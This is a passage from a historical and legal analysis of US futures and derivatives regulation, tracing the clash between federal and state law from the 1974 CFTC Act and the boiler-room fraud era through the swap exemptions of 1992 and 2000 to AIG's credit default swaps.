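The states made little use of this freedom, so for a quarter of a century they shared power over the exchanges more in law than in practice. Van Wart writes that they brought fewer bucket-shop cases every year, and that no court after 1947 applied a bucket-shop law to a valid contract traded on an exchange.

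### What had changed by 1974

In the early 1970s, crop failures in the Soviet Union, droughts in India and Africa, and two devaluations of the dollar raised foreign demand for American grain when supplies were short. At one point July soybeans rose from $3.31 to $12.90 a bushel. Consumers and farmers accused futures traders of manipulating prices.

Futures trading had grown at the same time. In the year to June 1973, traders made 35.6 million transactions in the commodities listed in the CEA, up 42 percent from the year before. The value of the contracts more than doubled, from about $184 billion to nearly $400 billion. These totals count the full value of the commodities promised, though traders delivered almost none of them. The average transaction grew from about $7,300 to about $11,200. Without that growth, the total would have reached only about $262 billion, so higher commodity prices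 probably explain more of the increase than the rise in trading does.

Purcell and Valdez (1976), in *The Commodity Futures Trading Commission Act of 1974*, trace the demand for hedging to a change in farm policy. The government had once held large stocks of grain and released them when prices threatened to rise sharply, so a miller could promise flour at a fixed price with little fear of what wheat would cost. Once those stocks no longer steadied prices, millers and merchants needed futures for protection, and banks became reluctant to lend against unhedged inventories. The wide price swings also attracted speculators.

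Much of the new trading was outside federal law. The CEA applied only to the products it named, and Congress had to amend the act to add another. The list in force in 1974 included eggs, Irish potatoes and frozen orange juice, but not silver, copper, coffee, sugar, lumber or foreign currencies. In 1975 silver became the most heavily traded future in the country, with 5.3 million contracts worth about $111 billion. Johnson notes that a farm product had always held that position before.

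Dishonest dealers could use the gap too. The CEA banned options only on the farm products it listed. Goldstein, Samuelson, a California firm, sold "naked" options, promising to pay customers if prices moved in their favor but holding neither the commodity nor a futures contract to cover the promise. Like a bucket shop, it could pay only while few customers won. The firm collapsed in 1973 and left its customers with heavy losses. Exchange officials feared for the reputation of their own business and joined the calls for reform.

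States also began to act, generally without using their old gambling laws. California banned certain options after the collapse. Arizona and Wisconsin brought commodity contracts under their securities laws, and officials or courts in Texas and Arkansas treated some futures as securities. Oklahoma had been the first state to legislate on commodity options, but a witness told the House Agriculture Committee that the sellers had simply moved to Texas.

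The federal regulator, the Agriculture Department's Commodity Exchange Authority, was weak even where it had jurisdiction. *Improvements Needed In Regulation Of Commodity Futures Trading* (1975), by Congress's auditors at GAO, found that since 1971 the Authority had mostly waited for complaints or referrals before investigating trading abuses. It had known for several years that the exchanges' trading records contained errors, and had done little or nothing to correct them. The auditors checked trades at five exchanges and found abuses. The department had argued that searching whole markets for abuses would cost too much for the benefit.

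### The exclusive-jurisdiction clause

The October 1974 statute created the CFTC as an independent agency and extended federal law to futures on practically anything. Its jurisdictional clause, whose wording lawyers still argue over, gave the CFTC exclusive authority over futures trading, with a proviso that preserved other regulators' powers outside that grant.

The central phrase, "exclusive jurisdiction", assigns authority to an agency. It does not list the kinds of state law that Congress meant to displace, although express preemption clauses usually do. Still, Congress had now declared the futures system exclusive, after Douglas emphasized in 1947 that it had not. The word "jurisdiction" worried Peter Rodino, chairman of the House Judiciary Committee, who feared that the House version would prevent state courts from enforcing ordinary contracts between brokers and customers. A Justice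 Department witness called the provision potentially the most troublesome in the bill. The Senate committee responded with an amendment clarifying that federal and state courts kept their jurisdiction.

The clause covers "accounts, agreements … and transactions", including options. In *Dickson*, Missouri law had applied to the broker through his separate agreement with the customer, even though the exchange contract might have been valid. The new wording put both the agreement and the exchange contract under the CFTC. It also addressed a dispute over managed accounts, in which a customer lets someone else choose the trades. Some courts and officials had considered these accounts securities, and industry witnesses wanted a single regulator for them.

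Those accounts and agreements have to involve "contracts of sale of a commodity for future delivery". Congress greatly broadened the meaning of "commodity" by adding all other goods and articles to the old list of farm products, along with all "services, rights and interests" in which futures are traded now or later. This definition is partly circular, because trading futures in something can make it a commodity. Coffee became a commodity under the Act because an exchange listed coffee futures, and an interest rate could become one in the same way.

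The Senate committee's text referred to contracts "traded or executed on a contract market", meaning a licensed exchange. The House version also covered "any other board of trade, exchange, or market", and the final statute kept those words. The CFTC's exclusive authority so extended beyond the exchanges it licensed, which became a problem when fraud spread among off-exchange sellers.

Under the House bill's proviso, nothing in the clause would limit the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, or any other regulator acting under federal law. Read literally, that nearly canceled the grant of exclusive authority. The Senate committee added "except as hereinabove provided" at the beginning and extended the protection to regulators acting under the laws "of any State". Suppose a broker in Ohio sells both shares and wheat futures. Under the Senate version, Ohio's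 securities officials can still police the sale of shares, but the opening words remove that protection if they try to regulate the wheat account. The wording leaves unclear whether Ohio could prosecute the wheat trade as gambling, because a prosecutor would argue that she was enforcing a general criminal law, not regulating futures.

### "Total chaos" and the contrary reading

The House hearings of 1973 and early 1974 produced little testimony about the states. A Senate witness raised the subject more fully in May 1974, describing a bill pending in Nebraska. The bill would have created a state futures commission and barred Nebraskans from trading on the Minneapolis exchange unless the exchange set up a delivery point in Nebraska. Minnesota officials had already asked whether other states should have such laws.

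Glenn Willett Clark, a law professor who had recently been Iowa's securities superintendent, argued most directly for preempting the states. He told the senators that the states were subjecting established exchanges to a "withering crossfire" of different rules, and that a dealer might have to change how it did business everywhere to meet one state's eccentric demands. When Herman Talmadge, the committee's chairman, asked whether he would preempt the states entirely, Clark replied, "Very definitely." Senator Dick Clark of Iowa added that otherwise "different State laws would just lead to total chaos."

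In September Senator Carl Curtis of Nebraska moved to delete the 1936 savings clause that Douglas had relied on. He wanted to ensure "that Federal preemption is complete". Talmadge agreed, and the Senate removed the clause. The conference committee, which reconciled the two chambers' bills, then reported that the CEA "would preempt the field insofar as futures regulation is concerned". Its members did not expect supplementary state regulation to be necessary.

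In another article on the Act, Johnson called the result an experiment in centralizing power that had preempted would-be regulators "at every level of government". Van Wart likewise concludes that Congress left the states no independent role in regulating futures. Neither was a detached observer, since both worked at Kirkland & Ellis, the Chicago law firm whose name partners had represented the Board of Trade in 1947. Johnson also later became chairman of the CFTC. Still, considerable evidence supports their view.

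The same record also supports a narrower reading. After stating that federal law would preempt the field, the conference report concluded that federal law would govern if a state law was "contrary to or inconsistent with" it. Curtis had used the same words. This wording is the ordinary test for conflict preemption, which would be unnecessary if Congress had preempted the whole field, since even a consistent state law would then be void. The committee's remark about supplementary regulation is a prediction that states would not need to act, and it doesn't clearly forbid them from acting.

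Talmadge also told the Senate that the bill would not exempt the industry from existing laws such as the antitrust statutes, and that the CFTC would not usurp the powers of other regulators. Johnson took this as reassurance that the SEC and similar agencies would keep their traditional work, which had never included futures. His explanation is plausible for the SEC, but the states had traditionally policed gambling and fraud. In 1975, months after the Act passed, a Senate report stated that preemption did not prevent states from enforcing their criminal antifraud laws. Congress was evidently willing to let some state laws apply to futures traders.

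The witnesses Van Wart quotes complained about securities officials, option statutes and Nebraska's proposed commission. They also did not ask Congress to override state gambling laws. The bucket-shop laws had fallen out of use, so the senators had little reason to consider them. This silence may mean that Congress never meant to displace such laws, or that no one imagined a state would try to use them against a licensed exchange.

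Congress removed each of the main grounds for the 1947 decision by making the CFTC's jurisdiction exclusive, deleting the savings clause and requiring federal approval of exchange rules. After 1974, a state that tried to license a futures exchange or write its trading rules would have had a very weak case. Brandeis's objection is harder to answer. Congress had specified who could regulate futures, but the exclusive-jurisdiction clause did not declare that a contract on a licensed exchange was valid in every state. The economist Holbrook Working had proposed such a declaration so that traders would no longer have to worry about bucket-shop laws.

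### Did exclusive jurisdiction produce financial futures?

The CFTC took over in April 1975, and exchanges soon began listing futures on interest rates. On September 11 the agency approved a Chicago Board of Trade contract on Ginnie Mae certificates, investments backed by pools of federally guaranteed home mortgages. In November it approved futures on 90-day Treasury bills at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, and in August 1977 futures on long-term Treasury bonds. A bank could use these contracts to protect itself against a change in interest rates, much as a grain elevator hedges against a fall in wheat prices. By June 1981 as many as 30 proposals for financial futures were awaiting a decision. Stock-index futures, whose value follows the prices of a group of shares, began trading in 1982.

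Financial futures are older than the 1974 Act, so the Act cannot be credited with creating them. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange introduced futures on foreign currencies in 1972, when currencies were not on the federal list and no federal statute protected the contracts from state law. The CFTC now corrects, in a footnote, earlier official histories that listed the Ginnie Mae contract as the first financial future. In July 1975 the agency allowed exchanges to continue trading a group of futures that had developed without federal regulation.

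The trading figures also weaken the case for the Act. Traders dealt in contracts worth about $598 billion in 1975, roughly 50 percent more than in the year to June 1973. But the earlier figure left out all unlisted commodities, including silver, which accounted for $111 billion in 1975, more than half of the apparent increase. The Ginnie Mae and Treasury bill contracts were approved too late in 1975 to add much. Among the periods with comparable figures, trading grew fastest between 1971–72 and 1972–73, when its value doubled while state and federal power still overlapped.

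Economic conditions are a simpler explanation for much of the innovation. The United States stopped exchanging dollars for gold at a fixed price in 1971, and the major currencies were floating by 1973. An importer who owed German marks in six months now faced a risk that fixed exchange rates had largely removed. Inflation reached double digits in 1974 and made interest rates harder to predict. Businesses would have wanted ways to hedge these risks under almost any division of authority between Washington and the states.

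An exchange can't always lawfully sell the hedges that traders want, and state law had influenced how exchanges designed their products. According to Working, American exchanges required delivery largely because customers who lost money could otherwise refuse to pay their brokers by arguing that the trade was a bet. He pointed out that exchanges in other countries worked well without this requirement. Currencies, Treasury bills and mortgage certificates can all be delivered, so futures on them could satisfy the old test of intent to deliver. A stock index can't be delivered, so the buyer and seller can only settle the difference in its value.

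Opponents of stock-index futures made this argument. In May 1981 Walter Auch, chairman of the Chicago Board Options Exchange, wrote to the CFTC that the proposed contracts were "a dressed-up form of wagering" on share prices. He argued that state bucket-shop laws would prohibit them even if the CFTC approved them. Auch's exchange competed for some of the same customers, but he was right that the contracts would have been vulnerable under many of the old statutes. Without federal protection, an exchange might have hesitated to spend money developing them. Exclusive jurisdiction probably mattered more for this product than for any earlier one.

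Exclusive federal jurisdiction may also have mattered by stopping laws that states had only begun to write. Silver and currency futures grew without federal protection from state law, but hardly any state was interfering with exchanges then. That was changing by 1974. If Nebraska's bill had passed and a dozen states had copied it, an exchange might have needed delivery points across the country or had to turn away customers from those states. No one can say how many states would have copied it. Exclusive jurisdiction took effect in every state at once, so researchers can't compare markets in states that had it with markets in states that didn't.

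The Act's other provisions complicate the question further. In 1974 Congress also created a stronger regulator, gave customers of the unlisted markets federal protection for the first time, and required exchanges to get approval for products they had been free to launch. The approval requirement could slow innovation. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange had needed no federal permission to launch currency futures in 1972. The Kansas City Board of Trade applied in June 1979 to list futures on the Value Line stock index and waited more than two and a half years to begin trading.

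## How off-exchange fraud brought the states back, 1978 to 1983

The CFTC's exclusive authority covered off-exchange sellers, so fraud among them soon took up much of the agency's time. The sellers worked from crowded telephone rooms called boiler rooms, and many bought nothing with their customers' money. Kenneth Levin, who was in prison for his part in selling nonexistent crude oil, estimated that he could open a boiler room for around $1,000. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published his testimony in *Commodity Investment Fraud* (1982).

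### London options and deferred delivery

In the mid-1970s the boiler rooms mostly sold London options. An option gives its buyer the right to buy or sell a commodity at an agreed price within a set time. The buyer pays a fee, called a premium, and cannot lose more than that. Federal law still banned options on the farm products that the CEA had listed before 1974, but dealers could lawfully sell options on metals, sugar and coffee traded in London. Customers could not easily check whether a dealer had bought the option. GAO's *Regulation of Commodity Futures Markets* (1978) quotes the CFTC's vice chairman as saying in 1976 that some of these options had "never been to London".

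After the CFTC suspended the sales in June 1978, many sellers switched to "deferred delivery" contracts. The customer paid a deposit on gold, silver or oil at the current price, and the seller promised to deliver it in six months or a year. An honest seller would buy the commodity, or a futures contract on it, in case the price rose. Raymond Day, who started Archaray Enterprises in 1978 with $900 and three telephones, rarely did. He paid his salesmen up to half of each sale and took in $2.5 million from about 270 customers. By one estimate, the contracts would have been worth more than $19 million if he had covered them all. He owed his customers far more than he had, as the owner of a bucket shop would in a rising market.

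The same people reappeared under new company names. Bobby Howell and Daniel Sledd ran three firms in turn. The first sold London options at 50 to 600 percent above cost. The second sold gold and silver supposedly stored in the Cayman Islands, and the third, in Clearwater, Florida, sold metals in Geneva vaults that did not exist. Together the firms took in at least $2.5 million.

Many of the customers were cautious people looking for protection against inflation. George Connor, a 70-year-old retiree who lived in a mobile home park in Pennsylvania, lost $77,690 to a Miami gold dealer. The dealer had sent him 35 gold coins along the way, which persuaded him that the business was real. Barbara Hess, 51, had sold the house she shared with her 83-year-old mother and wanted a safe place for the money. Before investing, she called the CFTC, which told her that Federal Gold and Silver of Minneapolis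 was registered and in good standing. In August 1979 she handed over about $33,500 and 42 gold coins, which was everything the two women had.

The CFTC's answer to Hess meant very little, because junior clerks in Chicago checked registration forms for completeness and obvious problems, and no one took fingerprints. The subcommittee's staff found one man who had worked for seven boiler rooms under four names. An official of New York's Better Business Bureau said that in many cases registration "was a license to steal". Salesmen encouraged customers to call the CFTC, because hearing that a firm was registered reassured them.

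### Lloyd, Carr

Alan Abrahams had been a fugitive for about three years when he arrived in Boston and founded Lloyd, Carr & Co. to sell London options. Michael Collora, the federal prosecutor who handled the case, told the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations that Abrahams obtained one kind of CFTC registration but never the kind option dealers needed. The CFTC first learned of him two months later, when he sued the agency.

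The firm kept selling for another 13 months while the lawyers argued in Boston, New York and Michigan. It raised about $28 million, and virtually all its customers lost their entire investment, because the firm did not pay even those whose options had made money.

The CFTC could bring civil and administrative cases but had to refer crimes to other authorities. About a year after it began looking at Lloyd, Carr, it asked the U.S. attorney in Boston for help. His office got a search warrant within 15 days, indicted 12 people within six months, and convicted all of them. Five went to jail. Abrahams had been able to treat a civil suit as a business expense, but not a criminal case.

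### An agency without the staff

The CFTC could have stopped the London options much earlier. In September 1976 one commissioner proposed suspending all option sales, but the other four voted him down. They preferred to write temporary rules, which the vice chairman expected to remove 90 to 95 percent of the incentive to stay in the business. An advisory committee had recommended against a ban, and many of its members had ties to exchanges or firms that hoped to trade options themselves.

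The most important rule required dealers to keep 90 percent of each customer's money in a separate account in the United States. British rules required dealers to send the full price of the option to London, so they had to find most of the money twice. The CFTC counted on this to drive out the weakest firms. Dealers sued, and a federal judge blocked the rule in December 1976. An appeals court upheld it in April 1977, but several of the largest dealers avoided complying for months afterward, and the U.S. Supreme Court did not turn down their appeal until November. The CFTC had expected to replace the temporary rules within about three months.

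The CFTC also had too few people to enforce its rules. In July 1977 its chairman said that it had 26 professional investigators for the whole country and had deferred or dropped a large number of cases. The agency employed about 450 people, while the SEC and the states together had about 3,500 to 3,800 regulating securities. A third of its enforcement spending that year went to options. By early 1978 it had won injunctions against about 60 firms and individuals but had put only about 14 companies out of business.

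GAO concluded that the decision to permit options had created a "regulatory vacuum". It reported that CFTC commissioners and staff widely agreed that few firms were selling options in 1975, and that the business grew sharply only after the agency chose to regulate it. The 1974 Act was therefore only partly to blame. Congress had excluded other regulators before the CFTC was ready, and the CFTC then allowed a product it couldn't police.

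The CFTC's position had improved little by 1982. Its customer-protection unit had 23 lawyers and nine investigators, while a single boiler room could employ 50 salesmen. The unit had no office in Florida, where most of the recent schemes had started. Johnson, by then the agency's chairman, said in September 1981 that it could not act as "a national fraud strike force".

### Exclusive jurisdiction as a defense

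State securities commissioners would normally have pursued these sellers. They license stockbrokers and investigate investment fraud under state securities laws, often called "blue sky" laws. But when a commissioner accused a boiler room of selling unregistered securities, its lawyer could reply that the contracts were commodity options or futures, which only the CFTC could regulate. A seller who called the contracts futures came close to admitting a violation of federal law, which required futures to trade on a licensed exchange, but the CFTC had so few investigators that the admission carried little risk.

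The CFTC often supported the argument. In 1976 it asked a New York court to cancel an order that barred a man named Love from the securities and commodities businesses, even though he had consented to it. The court refused. The following year the CFTC filed a brief in Arkansas against the state's attempt to act on a commodity case. The CFTC was defending its own authority rather than the sellers. But the state commissioners GAO contacted said that courts generally accepted the CFTC's claims and that they had stopped trying to bring such cases. In January 1978 the CFTC took a softer position, telling a Massachusetts court that an injunction under the state's consumer protection law would not conflict with federal law.

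Indiana had gone further in 1975, when it tried to make futures brokers register with the state. Registration burdens honest brokers as well as dishonest ones, and if every state imposed its own requirement, brokers would face the patchwork that Congress had wanted to prevent. An order to stop lying to customers creates no such burden. The exclusive-jurisdiction clause did not clearly distinguish registration requirements from such orders, and the courts reached conflicting decisions, which Van Wart analyzed in 1982.

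Prosecutors could still charge a seller under a state's general antifraud law or ordinary theft statute. But the officials who knew most about investment fraud usually had powers only under the securities statutes, so they had to hand their cases to attorneys general or local prosecutors with many other duties. When Hess wrote to Minnesota's attorney general, the office replied that the matter was outside its jurisdiction. State auditors had examined Federal Gold and Silver four months before she invested.

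Texas offers the clearest before-and-after comparison. Its securities commissioner, Richard Latham, said the effect of preemption had been "to fire the cops in the midst of the crime wave". He told the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations that his investigations of option sellers had produced 84 indictments against 28 people between April 1974 and January 1975. After the federal law took effect, his cases against commodity frauds fell nearly to zero.

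Latham wanted his powers back, but his own history complicates his argument. Before the 1974 Act, while the states had full authority, the naked-option firm Goldstein, Samuelson had offices in every state, including Texas, and sold contracts worth more than $88 million in under two years. New York's attorney general could prosecute commodity fraud civilly and criminally, yet his office estimated that 100 boiler rooms still came and went there each year. Inflation and the new popularity of gold also gave sellers a persuasive pitch. Preemption probably let many of them stay in business longer, but it doesn't explain why there were so many.

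### Counting the losses

The subcommittee's staff reported that customers had lost "at least $1 billion" to commodity frauds since 1975. The CFTC had no clear idea of the amount, so the staff worked it out from the records of receivers, whom courts appoint to collect a failed firm's assets for its customers. The receivers who replied reported on about 25,700 customers, who had invested $310 million and lost $197 million.

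The staff then set aside the largest and smallest firms and calculated that the other 28 had cost their customers an average of $4.9 million each. They assumed the same average loss at 111 other firms that the CFTC had sued, which brought the total to $739 million. Because they assumed that the CFTC had sued only half of the fraudulent firms, they doubled the total to almost $1.5 billion for 1976 to 1981.

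The evidence for losses of several hundred million dollars is fairly good, but the staff had no basis for calling $1 billion a minimum. They could reach that figure only by guessing how many firms the CFTC had missed. One investment pool, Chilcott, accounted for $60 million of the $197 million that receivers reported. Courts may also have been more likely to appoint receivers for large firms, in which case the average loss at firms in receivership was too high an estimate for the others.

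Few of these losses led to a prosecution. Postal inspectors opened 85 investigations of commodity fraud between fiscal years 1979 and 1981 and referred 34 to federal prosecutors. Prosecutors had completed nine of those cases, with 24 convictions. The CFTC opened 777 investigations in 1980 and only 88 in 1981, partly because it changed what it counted as an investigation. Its civil penalties rose over the same period, so it may have been concentrating on larger cases.

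Customers could also apply to the CFTC for "reparations", a procedure Congress intended as a quick alternative to a lawsuit. Dave Schonbach, an engineer from Delaware, applied after a Phoenix firm took $7,415 from him for a silver contract and stopped answering his calls. The CFTC replied that the firm was no longer at its address and that the agency would close his file unless he found the new address within 30 days. Between fiscal years 1978 and 1981, customers filed claims worth $125.5 million and recovered an estimated $3.6 million, or 2.9 percent. Many claims were still open, but no one in the staff's random sample had collected when the seller failed to respond. GAO had warned in 1978 that the backlog was growing, and it examined the program again before Congress renewed the CFTC's authority in 1982.

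### The repair of 1978

The CFTC's original authorization expired in 1978, so Congress had to reconsider the arrangement after only three years. GAO recommended giving the states power to act against option and commodity fraud. The CFTC proposed instead that states enforce the federal statute in federal court on behalf of their residents. State officials objected that this would leave out the securities commissioners and their experience, but Congress adopted a version of the CFTC's plan.

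The new provision, section 6d, let states sue in federal court to stop violations of the CEA. It also confirmed that state officials could enforce general antifraud laws in state courts. States still could not use their securities statutes, and section 6d did not let them bring criminal charges under the CEA.

The method worked best for well-staffed states. New York joined the CFTC's suit against Comercial Petrolera Internacional, the Panamanian company behind Levin's oil contracts, and its assistant attorney general welcomed the cooperation. But he said going to federal court was harder for states with fewer resources. Some state officials also needed permission from their legislatures to sue there.

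In January 1981, Texas and the CFTC together sued Robert Greenberg, who was selling deferred delivery contracts through the International Bullion Clearing Corporation. A judge issued a temporary order against him, but the court did not hold a hearing on a longer injunction until February 1982 and still had not ruled when Latham testified. Greenberg had set up the bullion company while the CFTC was suing him over an earlier crude oil business. Latham concluded that court orders could not stop a professional criminal.

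### The repair of 1982

By 1982 even the CFTC wanted the states to do more. It proposed letting them apply their own laws to off-exchange sales and to sellers who had failed to register, and the state securities administrators' association endorsed almost the same text. The House Committee on Agriculture's report on the bill, *Futures Trading Act of 1982* (1982), discusses the subject under the heading "Expanded Role for the States".

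The U.S. Congress's *Futures Trading Act of 1982* (1983) became law on January 11, 1983. Section 229 added a savings clause to the CEA, which begins, "Nothing in this Act shall supersede or preempt". Under the clause, state statutes still apply to transactions "not conducted on or subject to the rules of a contract market" (a licensed exchange) and to anyone required to register with the CFTC who "shall fail or refuse" to do so.

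Trades on licensed exchanges remained under the CFTC, as did certain off-exchange products from registered dealers, including options and "leverage contracts", a form of installment purchase of metals that four firms sold under a special exemption. Congress worded this part of the clause badly. It lists three kinds of transaction that states may regulate, joined by "or", and the second is any transaction not made on a foreign exchange. Read literally, that includes a wheat future traded in Chicago. Congress presumably meant that a transaction had to meet all three conditions, since otherwise it would have abolished the CFTC's exclusive jurisdiction, which it was trying to preserve.

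The same Act gave customers a right under the CEA to sue for their actual losses. It also made it a felony, punishable by up to five years in prison, for people in trades that required registration to steal customers' money, whether or not they had registered.

### One complaint under three laws

Suppose a customer in Dallas pays $7,415 for a contract on 4,500 ounces of silver, roughly the terms Schonbach accepted. The seller is in Phoenix and has never registered with the CFTC. When the price rises, the seller stops answering the phone, and the customer complains to the Texas securities commissioner.

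In late 1975 the Texas securities commissioner could try to use the state's securities statute, but the seller would argue that the contract was a commodity option and fell under the CFTC's jurisdiction, and the CFTC might file a brief agreeing. It was safer to refer the case to the CFTC or persuade a local prosecutor to charge the seller with theft or fraud.

In 1979 Texas could also sue the seller in federal court. There it would have to prove that the CEA applied, and would no longer have to deny that the contract was a commodity option. If Texas won, the judge could order the seller to stop, but by then, as with Greenberg, the seller might already have opened another company.

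In 1983 the commissioner could use the Texas securities statute again, and the seller's old defense would now hurt the seller. If the seller argued that the contract was an option under the CFTC's rules, he would be admitting that he should have registered, and the savings clause allows states to pursue sellers who fail to register. Calling the contract an ordinary off-exchange sale outside those rules would not help him either, because the clause also allows states to pursue those sales.

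The commissioner could still lose. The 1982 Act removed a federal obstacle but did not turn a silver contract into a security, so Texas would have to show that its own statute covered the sale. The seller could also claim that he had not been required to register. State administrators had asked Congress to make sellers prove it, but the clause does not do so. Even if the state won, the customer might recover almost nothing. U.S. Metals Depository, a New York boiler room, had taken about $8 million from nearly 2,000 people, and its receiver found less than $100,000.

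### The case against fifty enforcers

Robert Isaacson represented an association of futures trading advisors, who manage customers' money, before the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. He argued that fifty different sets of rules would make it impractical for honest advisors to serve the public. If one state limited commissions and another required special disclosures, a national firm would have to redesign its business for each state or stop selling in some. Customers would then have fewer legitimate choices.

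When Senator Warren Rudman questioned him, however, Isaacson agreed that states should be able to prosecute fraud under their securities laws. He opposed state rules on commissions and similar matters. The state administrators said they did not want to regulate the exchanges or register futures professionals, so the two sides were closer than their opening statements suggested. An honest firm can comply with fifty states' fraud laws much more easily than with fifty licensing systems.

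Congress did not draw that distinction in the savings clause, which preserved "any" state statute for off-exchange deals, including licensing rules and the old bucket-shop laws as well as laws against fraud. This hardly mattered when the seller was a boiler room, but it exposed honest off-exchange businesses to the laws of all fifty states. Congress narrowed the provision in 1992 to protect swaps.

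Collora raised a more practical doubt about relying on the states. He said Massachusetts had enormous difficulty building large fraud cases because it lacked nationwide subpoena power and had too few experienced investigators. Boiler rooms also tried not to sell to people in their own state, so local officials had less reason to pursue them. He thought states could get civil injunctions faster than the CFTC could, but that federal prosecutors would still have to bring most criminal cases.

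It is uncertain whether fraud fell after 1983. The staff's loss estimate ended in 1981, and the CFTC had not been keeping a running count. A decline would also be hard to attribute to the states, because the same Act strengthened federal penalties and private lawsuits. Gold and silver prices had also fallen well below their January 1980 peaks, so sellers who had relied on rising metal prices already needed a new sales pitch.

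## How Congress took swaps out of state gambling law, and what followed

Congress wrote the 1982 savings clause with boiler rooms in mind, but the clause preserved state law for nearly all off-exchange deals, including those between banks. By the mid-1980s banks and large companies were making private contracts called interest-rate swaps, in which two parties agree to make payments to each other for a set period. They calculate the payments on a sum called the notional amount, which usually does not change hands.

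Suppose a manufacturer has borrowed $10 million at a floating interest rate and wants a fixed one. It agrees to pay a bank 6 percent a year on $10 million, and the bank agrees to pay it the floating rate on the same amount. If the floating rate is 8 percent, the bank owes $800,000 and the manufacturer owes $600,000, so the bank pays the $200,000 difference, which covers the manufacturer's loan interest above 6 percent. If the floating rate falls to 5 percent, the manufacturer pays the bank $100,000.

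### Why dealers feared the old laws

Like a bucket shop and its customer, the parties to a swap settle by paying a difference, and neither delivers anything. Nineteenth-century courts called such an agreement a difference contract, and *Derivatives and the Legal Origin of the 2008 Credit Crisis* (Stout, 2011) describes the rule they applied to it. In *Irwin v. Williar* (1884), the U.S. Supreme Court held that if the parties only wanted to speculate on a price and pay the difference, their contract was a wager and "null and void".

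Courts made an exception if one party already faced a risk that the contract would offset, so a court might have enforced the manufacturer's swap. But a dealer usually passes on the risk by making an opposite swap with someone else, often another dealer. When both parties are dealers, neither has a loan to protect, and a court might have called their contract a bet.

State gambling law could matter even if no state prosecuted anyone, because the losing party could refuse to pay, as Dickson had done in Missouri, and ask a court to declare the contract void. The sums were large enough to make this tempting. In 1994 Procter & Gamble announced that it had lost $157 million on interest-rate derivatives. Derivatives are contracts, such as swaps, whose value depends on some other price or rate.

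Federal law also threatened swaps. Courts had defined a futures contract partly by its function of shifting the risk of price changes, which swaps also do. As GAO's *The Commodity Exchange Act* (1997) explains, a court could therefore find that a swap was a future, which would make it illegal and unenforceable under the CEA outside a licensed exchange. A swap that was not a future might still be void under state gambling law.

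In 1989 the CFTC announced that it would not regulate certain swaps as futures. This protected dealers from the CFTC, but their customers could still argue in court that the swaps were futures.

### The exemption of 1992

Congress went further in the Futures Trading Practices Act of October 1992. The act let the CFTC exempt almost any contract from nearly all of the CEA, as long as the exemption was consistent with the public interest and limited to certain participants, such as banks and large companies. The CFTC did not have to decide first whether the contract was a future.

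The same Act narrowed the savings clause. According to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code's *Commission operations* (2001), state and local laws on "gaming or the operation of 'bucket shops'" no longer applied to a transaction that "has received or is covered by the terms of any exemption" from the CFTC. Congress made an exception for "antifraud provisions of general applicability". The manufacturer could therefore sue under a state law against deception if a bank lied about the cost of canceling its swap, but it could not escape the contract by arguing that the swap was a bet.

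In January 1993 the CFTC exempted a broad group of swaps. According to GAO's *The Commodity Exchange Act* (1999), the parties to an exempt swap had to be banks, insurers, businesses of a certain size, individuals with more than $10 million in assets, or similar participants. They had to negotiate the main terms instead of using a standard contract, consider each other's ability to pay, and trade privately instead of on anything like an exchange.

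These conditions matched how the market then worked, but they also kept exempt swaps out of the clearinghouses that guarantee futures. If one party to a swap failed, the other bore the loss. The CFTC said it would consider a clearinghouse for swaps if someone proposed one.

GAO found that by 1997 the exemptions had reduced or eliminated the risk that most swaps would be unenforceable. The main exceptions were swaps tied to share prices, which did not qualify, and some agricultural contracts.

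### The exclusion of 2000

Dealers still depended on the CFTC, which could change its position. In May 1998 the agency, chaired by Brooksley Born, announced that it might begin regulating off-exchange derivatives, which implied that existing swaps could be illegal futures. That September Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that had used derivatives to bet on interest rates, nearly collapsed. The Federal Reserve arranged for banks to rescue it with almost $4 billion.

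The near-collapse seemed to support Born's concern, but the industry had appealed to Congress, which in October restricted the agency's power to make such rules. Other senior officials disagreed with her. In November 1999 a working group that included the heads of the Treasury and the Federal Reserve warned of a "cloud of legal uncertainty" over the market. The group thought this uncertainty could discourage innovation and that removing it would make the financial system safer.

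Congress largely adopted their view in the Commodity Futures Modernization Act, which President Clinton signed on December 21, 2000. One of its stated purposes was "to reduce systemic risk by enhancing legal certainty". The Act took most financial derivatives out of the CEA if both parties were "eligible contract participants". These included banks, insurers, and companies or individuals with more than $10 million in assets. The threshold for individuals was $5 million if they were managing a risk.

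Congress kept the protection from state gambling law and worded it more directly. The 1992 Act had removed certain laws from a list of those that survived preemption. Under the new clause, the CEA expressly displaced state and local laws that banned or regulated gambling or bucket shops. General antifraud law remained an exception. The clause protected the excluded swaps whether or not the CEA otherwise applied to them, and a separate provision in the U.S. Code (2009) gave the same protection to certain swaps offered by banks.

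When Congress barred the states from regulating futures in 1974, it created the CFTC to regulate them instead. In 2000, it exempted swaps from both state gambling law and most CFTC supervision. Federal banking agencies still supervised the banks that dealt in swaps, but no agency was responsible for the whole market.

### Credit default swaps and AIG

The notional amount of off-exchange derivatives worldwide rose from $95 trillion in 2000 to $672 trillion in 2008, according to figures Stout takes from the federal commission that investigated the financial crisis. Notional amounts are much larger than the money at stake. In the manufacturer's swap, a notional amount of $10 million produced a payment of $200,000. The contracts' market value was much smaller, but it also rose, from $3.2 trillion to $20.3 trillion.

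The 2000 Act may not have caused most of this growth. The market had reached about $88 trillion by the end of 1999, mostly in contracts that were already exempt. An estimate from 1994 put it at $12.1 trillion. If that figure is right, the market grew by about the same proportion in the five years before the Act as in the eight years after it. But the comparison is very rough, because the early estimates used different methods and GAO cites another of $47.5 trillion for March 1995.

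Credit default swaps grew faster than the rest of the market, from $6.4 trillion at the end of 2004 to $58.2 trillion at the end of 2007. The buyer pays a fee, and the seller promises to pay if a borrower defaults. A buyer might pay $2,000 to protect a $100,000 bond. If the borrower defaults and the bond is then worth $40,000, the seller pays $60,000. A swap is "covered" if the buyer owns the bond, which makes it work much like insurance, and "naked" if the buyer does not. Any number of people can buy naked swaps on the same bond.

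By September 2008, the insurance group AIG had written almost half a trillion dollars of credit default swaps through a subsidiary whose promises the parent company guaranteed. It ran out of cash before defaults were widespread, because its contracts required it to post collateral as market prices fell. Suppose AIG had protected $100 million of mortgage securities and their price fell to $80 million. The buyer might then demand $20 million in collateral, even if every homeowner was still paying. A cut in AIG's credit rating could increase the demand.

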